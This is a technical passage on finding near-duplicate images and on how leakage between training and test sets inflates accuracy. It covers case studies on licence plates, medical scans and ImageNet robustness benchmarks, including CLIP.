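A looser similarity threshold finds more copies but also lets in more false matches. Aubin and colleagues started from a threshold of 0.75, which SSCD's makers recommend because it gave 90% precision on their own test collection. They then looked at random pairs from similarity bands 0.05 wide. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, apart from template pictures such as the bar charts, and pairs below it were different pictures of related things. Checking samples this way takes little time and shows what the errors look like, which a single precision figure does not.

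*Institutional Books* used labelled examples to choose its threshold. The best value for SSCD on the 376 images was 0.83, but the project used a stricter 0.86 for the full collection. A stricter threshold makes sense there because the 376 images form only 70,500 pairs, too few to reveal a false-match rate of one in a million. More than half of the images also belonged to a duplicate group, a much higher share than in the full collection, so the same threshold would give lower precision on the full collection.

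The threshold should also depend on what happens to the matches. A program that deletes images automatically needs a strict threshold. If a person will look at every match between a test set and a training set, a looser one is better, since each false match takes only a few seconds to check. Combining two methods can also help. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on a visual reasoning system, describes a check that uses both a hash, with a limit of eight differing bits, and embeddings. When the two disagree, a measure of structural similarity between the pictures decides. None of these thresholds is reliable against people who alter images to avoid a match.

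### Merging pairs into groups

A search produces pairs of matching images, but removing duplicates requires groups, so that one image from each group can be kept. The usual method, union-find, starts with every image in its own group and merges two groups whenever an image in one matches an image in the other. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group, even if A and C look nothing alike. Long chains of matches can join thousands of unrelated images, and a single false match is enough to merge two large groups.

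The largest SSCD group in *Institutional Books* contained 824,599 decorative items, and the next largest contained 418,436 barcodes. The search returned at most 30 neighbours per picture, so it found at most about 25 million direct matches among the decorative items. These items form 3.4 × 10¹¹ pairs, so fewer than one pair in 10,000 matched directly, and the rest were linked only through chains of matches. Keeping only one picture from this group would have meant discarding over 800,000 others, many of them similar only in style.

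To reduce false matches, the project treated pictures as duplicates only if they shared both a hash group and an SSCD group. This reduced the collection by 19.6%, whereas SSCD alone would have reduced it by 31.0% and the hash alone by 22.2%. Schlett and colleagues instead merged overlapping groups of face photographs, compared every pair within each group using a face recognition program, and removed images that fell below a set similarity. Another option, which needs less computation, is to choose one image to keep and delete only those that match it directly.

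### Duplicates among half a million medical scans

*Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Cancer Research Center, applied these methods to 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets to find out how often such datasets reuse each other's scans. File checksums were of limited use because people who republish a scan often change its format, brightness range or resolution.

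Their perceptual hash is simpler than pHash. It shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 blocks, finds the median brightness, and writes 1 for every block above the median and 0 for every other block, which gives a 4,096-bit code. An index of 1,024 search trees finds likely matches. Each tree divides the codes into small compartments in a different way, and the search looks only at codes that share a compartment with the query. Two scans count as duplicates if their codes differ in at most 100 positions.

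| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Duplicate pairs found by hashing | 56,051 |
| Of these, pairs with identical codes | 44,727 |
| Further pairs found by other means | 62,436 |
| All duplicate pairs | 118,487 |
| Scans with at least one duplicate | 64,888 |
| Scans left after removing surplus copies | 524,250 |

The "other means" were versions of the method adapted to particular datasets, for instance by limiting the brightness range before hashing, and manual tracing of which datasets had borrowed from which. Hashing alone found fewer than half of the known pairs. Removing the surplus copies shrinks the collection by 7.2%. When the researchers counted the 782 datasets from one repository as one, 136 of the remaining 253 overlapped with at least one other, and 107 of them were connected in one cluster.

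The team also altered 883 CT scans to see which changes the hash tolerates:

| Change to the scan | Altered copy within 100 bits | Altered copy closer than any other altered scan |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the brightness range | 96.2% | 99.7% |
| Cutting two voxels (3D pixels) off each side | 8.7% | 99.1% |
| Adding two voxels to each side | 7.8% | 95.7% |

Although a tiny crop pushed most copies past the threshold, the copy was nearly always still the closest of the 883 to the original. The hash had kept enough information to recognise the scan, but the threshold excluded it. A looser threshold would find more of these copies, but a collection of half a million scans has many more unrelated scans that could be equally close.

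For each type of change, none of the 778,806 pairs of different scans fell within 100 bits. By the rule of three, the false-match rate could still be almost four per million, even if we treat all the pairs as independent. The full collection has about 1.6 × 10¹¹ pairs, so that rate would produce about 600,000 false matches. We would have to check the actual matches to show that the true number was much lower.

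Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by hand, each made up of a scan and the closest candidate from the index. Of the 1,000 pairs that the hash had flagged as duplicates, 989 were duplicates. Of the 4,000 pairs it had not flagged, 974 (24%) were duplicates it had missed. Many of these were different reconstructions of one scan (images computed in different ways from the same scanner data) or different contrast phases (images taken at different times after an injection of dye). A narrower definition of "duplicate" would give fewer misses.

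Recall can't be calculated from these counts alone, because the researchers chose to check four times as many unflagged pairs as flagged ones. The counts give 989 out of 989 + 974, or 50%. If the researchers had checked 1,000 of each and found the same proportions, there would have been about 244 misses, and the result would have been 80%. A valid estimate has to weight the proportions of duplicates among flagged and unflagged pairs by the number of each in the whole collection. For example, if the collection had 50,000 flagged and 400,000 unflagged pairs, the method would have found about 49,000 duplicates and missed 97,000, and recall would be 34%.

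Even a weighted estimate would cover only each scan's closest candidate. A scan with five copies would contribute one pair, and a copy that the index did not return as the closest candidate would contribute none. For the same reason, the 24% does not apply to unflagged pairs in general, nearly all of which show unrelated scans. Hashing found 47% of the study's known duplicate pairs. If nearly all the known pairs are genuine, hashing's recall over all duplicates cannot be much higher than 47%, and it is probably lower because the researchers regard their total as a minimum.

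*Pixelis* instead estimates how many near-duplicates remain after filtering from a uniform random sample of pairs, which needs no weights. But duplicates are very rare among all possible pairs. If 100,000 duplicate pairs remain among a million images, they make up one pair in five million, and a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain none. A more productive approach is to draw images at random and inspect the closest few neighbours of each, which estimates the share of images that still have a copy nearby. The neighbours should come from a different method than the one used for filtering, in order to find copies that the filtering method places far apart.

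## Removing near-duplicates from test sets, and how much error they hide

Copies of training images in a test set hide some of a model's errors, and related images, such as others of the same patient or vehicle, can do the same. In 2020, Barz and Denzler found such copies in the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Other researchers have since found related images in collections of licence plates, brain scans, eye scans and blood cells. When they kept related images from appearing in both the training and test sets, error rates rose, with increases ranging from almost nothing to about fourfold.

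### Four ways in which images are related

- Exact copies have the same bytes or the same pixels.
- Near-duplicates show the same picture at another size, compression or orientation. They include altered copies that the makers of a collection add to enlarge it, a practice called augmentation.
- Images of the same patient or vehicle may look quite different, but they share anatomy or a plate number.
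- Adjacent slices come from neighbouring positions in one three-dimensional scan, so they show almost the same tissue.

Huang and colleagues point out that exact copies and near-duplicates can be found from the images alone, while finding the other two kinds requires patient, examination or slice numbers, which many public collections leave out. They also describe leakage that can happen without related images. If someone calculates a statistic such as average brightness over the whole collection before splitting it, then uses that statistic to prepare the training images, information about the test set reaches the model.

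Whether two images count as near-duplicates depends on the model's input. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Laroca, Estevam and colleagues (2023) count any two images of the same licence plate as near-duplicates, because plate readers usually work on a cropped and straightened plate, which looks much the same in every photograph. They accept that the same two photographs may be different enough for one to be used in training and the other in testing if the program only has to locate the plate in a street scene.

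### Random splits and group splits

Suppose a collection has k photographs of each vehicle, and a random split puts each photograph in the training set independently with probability t. The probability that the training set contains another photograph of the same vehicle as a given test photograph is then 1 − (1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹. If two thirds of the images go into training, this is 67% for two photographs per vehicle, 89% for three and 99% for five.

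The remedy is to split by group:

1. Give every image a group label, such as a patient number or the text of the plate.
2. Search for copies, and merge any groups that a copy connects.
3. Assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets, keeping the mix of classes similar.
4. Make augmented copies only after the split, and only of training images.
5. Search for remaining links between the sets with a looser threshold or a different method.

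*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, groups images whose hashes differ from a central image's by at most six bits. It defines the leakage rate as the share of test images with a member of their group in the training set. This rate is 75% for a random split and zero for a split that keeps each group together. The zero is guaranteed, because the same hash defines the groups and measures the leakage. Two similar images near the edges of different groups can still be divided between the training and test sets.

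In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product photographs collected from the web, 60.5% of test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set after a random split. After a group split, a looser search still found 49 near-identical pairs across the two sets, affecting at most 0.9% of test images. No split can remove test images that were also among the web pictures used to train a network earlier.

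Images should be split into training and test sets by the largest unit that will be new to the system in use. For *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) used images of single blood cells cut from about 200 microscope slides. They could read a slide code in only 86.5% of the file names, so they grouped the images by case number, which was in all of them. A plate reader that will run on new cameras should be tested on cameras, as well as plates, that are not in its training set. *LPLCv2* (2026), which presents a dataset for judging whether plates are legible, reports that its predecessor's splits had the same cameras in both sets, and adds splits that keep them apart.

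Groups of different sizes rarely add up to the planned proportions. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025) kept each plate within a single set. It aimed for 4,000, 2,000 and 4,000 short image sequences and got 3,965, 2,030 and 4,005, a negligible difference.

### An upper limit on the hidden error

Let d be the share of test images with a relative in training. The measured error rate is then

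measured error = d × (error on images with a relative) + (1 − d) × (error on the rest).

The error rate on test images with a relative can't be lower than zero, so the error rate on those without one is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − d, where d is the share of test images with a relative. This limit is 1.25 times the measured rate if d is 20%, and five times the measured rate if d is 80%. A tester can calculate it from the measured rate and a count of duplicates, without training anything. Applying the limit to new images in general assumes that the test images without a relative are about as difficult as new ones.

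### Licence plates

Laroca and colleagues examined the two most popular collections for plate reading. AOLP contains 2,049 images from Taiwan in three parts: access control, traffic law enforcement and road patrol. Under protocol A, researchers split all of it at random, two to one. Under protocol B, they train on the first two parts and test on road patrol. CCPD is a far larger collection, taken with handheld cameras by staff of a parking company in a Chinese city. The team trained six well-known text-reading networks on the usual splits and on new splits without duplicates:

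| | AOLP, protocol A | AOLP, protocol B | CCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images in the usual split | 683 | 611 | about 157,000 |
| Of these, with a duplicate in training | 46.9% | 67.6% | 19.1% |
| Average error rate, usual split | 1.7% | 1.4% | 19.7% |
| Average error rate, no duplicates | 4.6% | 3.4% | 22.4% |
| Increase | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Upper limit from the formula above | 1.9 times | 3.1 times | 1.2 times |

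A plate counts as an error if any character is wrong. On AOLP, every network's error rate more than doubled. Under protocol A, the error rate of the best network, TRBA, rose from 0.82% to 3.06%.

The three comparisons don't isolate the effect of duplicates equally well, because the team removed them in three different ways. For protocol A, they drew a new split of the same size, keeping all images of each vehicle in either the training set or the test set. The increase in error is larger than the formula allows, so duplicates in the old test set can't fully explain it. The new test images may be harder by chance, and the new training set probably covers fewer different plates, since it no longer contains a photograph of nearly every vehicle.

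For protocol B, they kept the trained networks and deleted the 413 duplicated images from the test set, which left 198. The published rates imply that the networks misread about 0.4% of the deleted plates and 3.4% of the remaining ones. Some of that gap may arise because vehicles that appear in several parts of the collection have clearer plates.

CCPD gives the fairest comparison because the team left the test set unchanged and replaced the duplicates in the training set with other images. The average share of plates read correctly fell from 80.3% to 77.6%. If the whole fall came from the 19.1% of test images that had lost their duplicates, accuracy on those images fell by about 14 percentage points. STAR-Net, the network with the largest fall, misread more than 8,000 additional plates.

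Accuracy fell most on difficult images. On CCPD's blurred plates, it dropped by an average of 6.8 points, and STAR-Net's fell from 58.7% to 46.4%. On images taken in bad weather, where all the networks read at least 98% correctly, the average drop was 0.3 points. A network that has learned a plate from a sharp photograph may be able to fill in characters it can't read in a blurred one. The blurred part may also have contained more duplicates, but the paper gives no count for each part.

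Duplicates also changed which network looked best. Under protocol B, CNNG dropped from first place to third once the duplicates were removed. Laroca and colleagues conclude that duplicates may have held back better plate readers that memorise less. This example is weak evidence for that, because CNNG originally led TRBA by about one plate out of 611, and TRBA led on the cleaned set by about one plate out of 198. Protocol A provides somewhat stronger evidence, because CNNG fell from second to fourth there, about nine plates behind the two leaders. On CCPD, only the fourth and fifth places switched.

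Other collections have the same problem. In ReId, a set of low-resolution plates with an official split, 68.6% of the test images had a duplicate in training. Some vehicles in the CLPD collection also appear in ChineseLP, so a model trained on one and tested on the other is tested partly on plates from its training data. The 118,487 duplicate pairs among public medical scans create the same risk when a model is trained on one medical dataset and tested on another.

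Some newer work keeps the plates in its test set out of its training data. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* cites the 2023 finding as its reason for doing so. The test set for the *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026) has 3,000 image sequences, each of a different vehicle, and none of their plates appears in the training data. But *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) splits its images at random, to be consistent with other studies. A buyer comparing published accuracies should therefore first check how each paper split its images.

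### Brain scans

Comparing a test with and without duplicates is difficult because removing images also changes the size and mix of the training set. Huang and colleagues controlled for both in their study of brain tumours. Their hash linked 1,174 of 4,955 training slices, or 23.7%, to the test set. They built one series of training sets without any linked slices. For a second series, they replaced about 38% of the slices in those sets with linked ones, keeping the number of slices for each tumour class and viewing direction the same. They trained the network on both series with five random seeds and tested it on the same 995 slices.

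Accuracy was 2.6 points higher with the linked slices (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2), and it was higher for every seed. The error rate was about 0.9% with them and 3.5% without them, so the duplicates hid about three quarters of the errors. As with the blurred plates, the gain was largest where the network was weakest. Sensitivity for meningioma, the hardest class for the network, was 7.5 points higher, which accounts for about 23 slices of the total gain of 26.

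The result applies to an artificial mixture. The original training set had more slices but a lower share of linked ones, so the effect there could be larger or smaller. The team also couldn't match the hospitals or collections the slices came from, because the dataset doesn't record them.

The cleaned series may also still contain patients from the test set. The hash can't replace patient ID numbers for finding them, because it misses most pairs of slices from the same person. On the dataset with known patients, loosening the hash's threshold from six bits to ten raised the share of these pairs it found from 5.8% to 14.0%, but only 39.1% of the matches at ten bits were from the same person.

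Raw counts of near-duplicates can also overstate copying. In a collection that Huang and colleagues had split strictly by patient, 60.0% of the test slices still counted as near-duplicates of training slices under the hash, because slices through different heads look alike. A count needs a baseline, ideally from scans of the same type and a training set of the same size that is known to share no patients with the test set. If that baseline is 60%, a finding of 65% is weak evidence of copying.

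### A release announced as free of duplicates

Version 2 of a popular brain tumour dataset on the website Kaggle came out in February 2026. It has 5,600 training and 1,600 test images, and its curator stated that duplicates and overlap between the two sets were gone. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, found that 1,269 of the test images, or 79%, had a copy in the training set. Their audit had six steps:

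1. They compared checksums of the pixels to find exact copies.
2. They compared 64-bit hashes and accepted pairs that differed in at most eight bits, provided that small versions of the two images also had a correlation of at least 0.95.
3. They repeated this for all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirror images.
4. They linked files with "aug" in their names to the images from which someone had made them.
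5. They matched every image to the older public collections that the dataset draws on. One of these lists its patients, which gave them the patient for 4,846 of the 5,400 tumour images.
6. They inspected 130 accepted pairs and 40 rejected ones by eye.

The third step, adding turned and mirrored versions, made the largest difference. Without them, the audit linked only 757 test images, or 47%, to the training set. Slices from the source collection had typically entered the dataset once as a mirrored greyscale file and once as an unmirrored colour file, and an ordinary hash does not match the two. All 130 accepted pairs showed the same image or the same examination, but so did most of the 40 rejected pairs, which suggests that 79% is, if anything, too low.

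Patient overlap was even more widespread. Of the 917 test images from the collection with patient numbers, 915 shared a patient with the training set. The formula for random splits predicts this. That collection has about 13 slices per patient, and 78% of images are in training, so a test slice almost always has at least one other slice from the same patient in the training set.

To measure the effect, Duong and colleagues trained the same models on the same images under two grouped splits. The first kept together only the copies found in their initial, incomplete audit, while the second kept together all copies and all images of each known patient. For most models, accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower under the stricter split. Large pretrained networks lost 3.3 to 3.6 points and ended at around 94%, so their error rate more than doubled. Because the first split was already partly clean, the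 comparison doesn't measure the full effect of the official split.

The pretrained networks lost 3.7 to 4.0 points on images that had a copy in training under the looser split, and 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that shared only a patient with the training set. They showed no clear change on images with neither link. Having another slice from the same patient in training therefore helped about as much as having a copy, so removing only the copies would have left much of the problem.

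Even the stricter split did not make the test representative. All 1,400 training gliomas came from one collection, but 76 test gliomas came from another. The pretrained networks correctly classified only 46% to 62% of these 76 and classified most of the rest as meningioma. Some of the 76 may be mislabelled, because the curator had meant to replace gliomas from that collection due to wrong labels. A group split measures how a model would do on a new source only if the groups are sources.

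### Slices and cells from the same patient

Optical coherence tomography, or OCT, uses light to make a three-dimensional scan of tissue such as the retina. Neighbouring slices can be less than a fiftieth of a millimetre apart and share both structures and noise. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, trained one small network on several public collections, splitting each by single image and by patient or whole scan:

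| Collection | Accuracy, split by image | Accuracy, split by patient or scan |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, two classes | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Retina, Srinivasan, three classes | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Retina, Kermany version 2, four classes | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Retina, Kermany version 3, four classes | 73.8% | 67.1% |

The loss ranges from 4 to 30 points. Tampu and colleagues suggest that it was small for breast tissue because telling cancer from healthy tissue was easier, so near-duplicates helped the network less. The Srinivasan collection has only 45 patients, and accuracy on it under the stricter split varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

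The Kermany collection came with an official split, which many researchers used unchanged. In version 2, 92% of the test images belonged to patients who were also in the training set. Version 3 has no such overlap. The same network scored 91.1% on version 2's official split and 70.4% on version 3's, although the two versions also differ in their images. Published accuracies for this collection are hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

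For malaria, the gap is much smaller. Cells from one slide share stain, lighting and focus, but most researchers had split the cells between training and test sets at random. When Hou and colleagues split by case instead, the accuracy of their own network fell from 97.1% to 95.6%. That drop is within the variation between runs, partly because each test set now contained only about 30 cases. All eight networks they tested lost accuracy, by 0.25 to 1.45 points. This suggests the effect is real, though the eight results are not independent because they come from the same cells.

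A leak that barely changes the headline accuracy can still lead developers to choose the wrong design. In each of four comparisons under the random split, a component of the network seemed to add between 0.4 and 0.8 points. Under the split by case, these gains shrank to less than the variation between runs, and two became slightly negative. Another variant had seemed to raise accuracy on images from other laboratories by 7.0 points, but after training on the stricter split the gain was 1.8 points, with a variation of 5.5.

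### When duplicates barely matter

If few test images have near-duplicates, there is little error to hide. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, found that only 5.3% of 1,224 microscope images of mouth tissue belonged to groups of duplicates. After they cleaned the collection, their standard model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random cancer image above a random healthy one, rose from 89.4% to 90.9%.

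The reason was that fourteen images appeared twice and were mistakenly given conflicting labels, once as cancer and once as healthy, so no model could be right about both copies. Removing these 28 files apparently helped more than separating the other duplicates hurt. However, the collection has about five images per patient and no patient numbers, so the result does not show that having the same patients in the training and test sets is harmless there.

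Relatives also hide little error when the model would have been right anyway, as with CCPD's bad-weather images. Sometimes they belong in the test, for example when a car park's plate reader is trained on photographs of season-ticket holders' plates and will keep reading those plates. New photographs of the same plates are then the right test for that job. Measuring the error rate for visitors' plates requires a separate test with vehicles that were not in the training set.

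### When removing duplicates biases the test

Deleting every test image that has a copy in training, or that shares a patient with a training image, is safe only if the remaining images resemble the deleted ones. They did not in the Kaggle dataset, where all 400 tumour-free test images had a copy in training. The images without a copy therefore included no healthy scans and could not be used to measure specificity. Also excluding images of patients who appeared in training left 87 images, of which 74 were gliomas from the second source. Pretrained networks classified 30% to 37% of these 87 correctly, compared with at least 98% of the images with a copy. Most of this gap comes from the unfamiliar source and possible label errors, so it does not measure the effect of copying.

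Duong and colleagues had made a related mistake. In the first version of their paper, they compared test images with and without copies and concluded that leakage added less than half a point. But the two groups came from different sources, and the audit had missed most of the copies. They withdrew the estimate after retraining the models under both splits. The comparison in *Scoring, Not Learning* may have a similar problem. Its network scored 43.8% on test images with an identical twin in training and 28.7% on the rest, but photographs that turn up repeatedly in web searches may also be easier to recognise.

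Testers can also delete too much. In Huang and colleagues' collection with a clean split by patient, removing every slice with a near-duplicate would delete 60% of a valid test set. The remaining slices would be the unusual ones, so the measured error rate would probably be too high.

Removing the related images from the training set, as Laroca and colleagues did for CCPD, is usually better than removing them from the test set. The test images then stay equally difficult, so any change in the error rate comes from the training data. This requires retraining, which the buyer of a finished system can't do. A buyer can instead collect new images of patients or vehicles that the supplier could not have had, and report the results separately for each class and source.

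## Testing on images unlike the training data

A test set without copies gives a fair error rate for new images of the same kind as the training images. The images a system has to classify in use often differ from the training images, which researchers call distribution shift. Each kind of difference needs its own test. The images may look different, the mix of classes may change, familiar objects may appear in unusual poses or places, and some images may show nothing that the classifier has a class for.

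### Four kinds of shift and how to test for them

**Changed appearance.** Blur, fog, compression or a new camera changes how a picture looks but not what it shows. The tester can alter labelled test images by program and compare the answers before and after. This takes little work because the labels stay valid, but a program only imitates real conditions. Photographing the same things again is a better check. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, altering 1,000 ImageNet pictures by program and also using photographs of the same pictures displayed on a screen and printed on paper.

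Embeddings can help testers spot a drop in accuracy when labels are scarce. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the altered versions of a picture spread further apart in the embedding space. After fitting that line on labelled images, a tester can estimate the drop in accuracy from the spread alone.

**Changed mix of classes.** If the pictures within each class look the same as before, the tester can reweight the existing class error rates by the new class shares, estimated by labelling a few hundred recent images. The classifier's outputs may also need correcting, because they reflect the mix in the training set. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs gives a picture 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, but only 10% of the animals in use are dogs. The correction multiplies each output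 by the new share of its class divided by the old one, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for dog and 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 for cat. The probability of a dog is then 0.14 / 0.68, or 21%. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well calibrated the original outputs were.

**Unusual examples of known classes.** A random sample will contain few unusual examples, such as a chair lying on its side. The tester therefore has to list the conditions that matter, such as odd angles, partly hidden objects and unexpected places, and collect a set number of pictures for each. They should choose the pictures without looking at the classifier's answers, because otherwise the error rate mostly reflects how hard they searched for failures.

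**Objects of no known class.** A classifier that must always name one of its classes gets every picture of anything else wrong. If these pictures make up a share u of the total and the error rate on the rest is e, the total error rate is u + (1 − u)e. An error rate of 4% on known classes becomes 8.8% overall if one picture in 20 shows something else. To test for this, the tester adds pictures of other things that are likely to appear in use and counts how often the system gives a confident answer. This count also shows how well any automatic check for unfamiliar images works.

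Several of these changes usually happen at once when a network moves to a new site, as they did when Huang and colleagues tested their brain scan network on other collections. To find out how much each change contributes, testers have to alter one thing at a time, on the same objects.

### Why classifiers rely on backgrounds and textures

An image's label doesn't specify which part of the picture it describes, so training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label.

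Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 of camels, 950 of them on sand. A rule that looks only at the ground gets 95% right. A rule based on the animal's shape might get 90%, because some animals are partly hidden. Training will favour the ground rule or some mixture of the two. A random test set from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the ground rule gets 95% there too. On a farm where half of each species stands on grass, the ground rule gets 50%, while the shape rule still gets 90%. A feature like the ground is called a shortcut. In medical images, a shortcut can be a mark that only one hospital's scanner leaves.

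Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how far a network can come to depend on the look of photographs. They used CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", fits it best. The team sorted web pictures by texture. Pictures with detailed surfaces counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified surfaces, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures:

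| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample, about 8–14% renditions | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A sketch of a dog shows its outline but not its fur or the light and shadow. The network trained only on photographs was slightly better than the other two on photographs but less than half as good on renditions. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to photographs, yet it would have ranked first of the three in an ordinary test on photographs. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of texture, because drawings also have different lighting and plainer backgrounds.

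### Four test sets based on ImageNet

Researchers have built many test sets to measure how ImageNet classifiers cope with shift. Four are especially common:

- ImageNetV2 (2019) is a newly collected set of ordinary pictures for the same classes. It tests whether years of tuning on the original validation images have made scores there too high.
- ImageNet-C (2019) applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The usual score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and multiplies by 100, so lower is better.
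- ObjectNet (2019) varies the viewpoint, rotation and background of objects. About 18,500 of its pictures belong to 113 classes that match ImageNet's, according to *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026).
- ImageNet-A (2021) has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes. As Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, its makers kept a photograph only if ResNet-50 networks got it wrong and gave the correct class a probability below 15%. People get about 90% right.

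ImageNet-A shows how quickly scores have risen. In *DINOv2* (2023), a network called MAE that had learned only from ImageNet scored 10.2%, and OpenCLIP, which had learned from two billion web pictures, scored 63.8%. In August 2025, *DINOv3* (2025) compared leading public networks by keeping each one fixed and training a simple classifier on its embeddings:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
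|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 56.5% | 54.5% | 40.0 |

These scores are more than a year old, and newer models may well have passed them. The networks are still available, so the best results in 2026 are at least this high. An older network with 22 billion weights had already reached 83.2% on ImageNetV2, under a slightly different procedure.

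Models may have little room left to improve on ImageNet-A. If the images that Guo's annotator checked were typical, about 10% of the dataset's labels are wrong, and a perfect classifier could not score much above 89%.

Smaller networks in common use do far worse. In November 2026, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale tested networks with up to 304 million weights (DINOv3 has seven billion), and their accuracy on ImageNet-A was only 27.1% (*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, 2026). A buyer needs the score of the network inside the product, because the best published score may be three times as high.

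An error rate on ImageNet-A also doesn't apply to everyday photographs, because the dataset's makers chose hard pictures. ImageNetV2 is more informative about ordinary use. Its pictures look like those in ImageNet, yet all the networks in the table lost between 7 and 10 points on it.

### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on shifted ones too. If you plot one accuracy against the other, models with similar training tend to fall on a line. *DINOv3* compares nine public networks under the same procedure. A straight line fitted to their ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores predicts every ImageNetV2 score to within 0.8 points. The relation is much looser for the unusual pictures in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where the same method misses by up to 6 and 7 points respectively.

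The line makes it possible to separate two reasons for a good score under shift. A model may simply be better at everything, or it may cope with the shift better than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. Effective robustness measures the latter:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy that the line predicts from ordinary accuracy

Researchers usually fit the line to models trained only on ImageNet. For a model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts about 14% accuracy on the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set. If the model gets 45% right, its effective robustness is the difference, 31 points. A supplier who reports a gain on foggy images should be able to show that the gain exceeds what the line predicts, since otherwise any better classifier would have brought the same gain.

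Accuracy on ordinary test images can be a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones when models were trained on different data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists two versions of CLIP with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 63.4% for OpenAI's original and 62.9% for one trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of web pictures. OpenAI's version leads by about ten points on ImageNet-A (31.4% to 21.6%) but trails by about seven on ImageNet-Sketch (42.3% to 49.4%).

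Accuracy on ordinary photographs can also rise without any gain on images unlike the training data. When the same team added ImageNet's training pictures to a web collection, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet and from 54.2% to 59.7% on ImageNetV2, which has ordinary photographs of the same 1,000 classes. On ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds, accuracy slipped from 44.8% to 44.0%.

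Damage to the image can also reverse a ranking. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 on the other four tests in the table but does worse on ImageNet-C, scoring 30.0 against 24.1 (lower is better). Someone who used the ImageNet column to choose between the two for a camera that often produces blurred pictures would pick the wrong one.

### Whether CLIP had already seen similar pictures

CLIP's training data consists of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and some may closely resemble the test pictures, so its effective robustness could be a form of leakage. The first evidence supported this explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had near-duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those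 with no similar picture there.

Sketches that are common on the web may simply be easier to recognise, so the team removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again:

1. They started with 201 million pictures, made up of a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and ImageNet's training set.
2. For each sketch in the test set, they measured its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set.
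3. They deleted every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. This removed 8.3 million pictures, or about 4%.
4. They trained a new CLIP network on the rest.

The new training set was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% that the line predicts. Close matches explain about 5 of the roughly 36 percentage points by which CLIP exceeded the line. For each of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the same procedure removed fewer than 300,000 pictures and changed accuracy by less than half a point.

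The pruning did not remove every sketch, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. It removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog but left sketches of other animals and objects, from which a network could learn how sketches depict things in general. The 2024 follow-up found that even after pruning for six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or about 11 million, were renditions.

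When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP only on photographs, its accuracy on most sets of renditions, such as drawings, was around 40% of what it reached when trained on an equally large random sample of web images. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so they expect it to hold for larger ones. CLIP recognises drawings well mainly because it has trained on many drawings, even if few of them are copies of the test images.

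On the unusual photographs in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, by contrast, the network trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as networks trained on the full mixture, so the web's drawings don't explain CLIP's advantage on these test sets. The web's many photographs of objects at odd angles might explain it, but testing this would require removing all such photographs from the training data, and nobody has a reliable way to define them.

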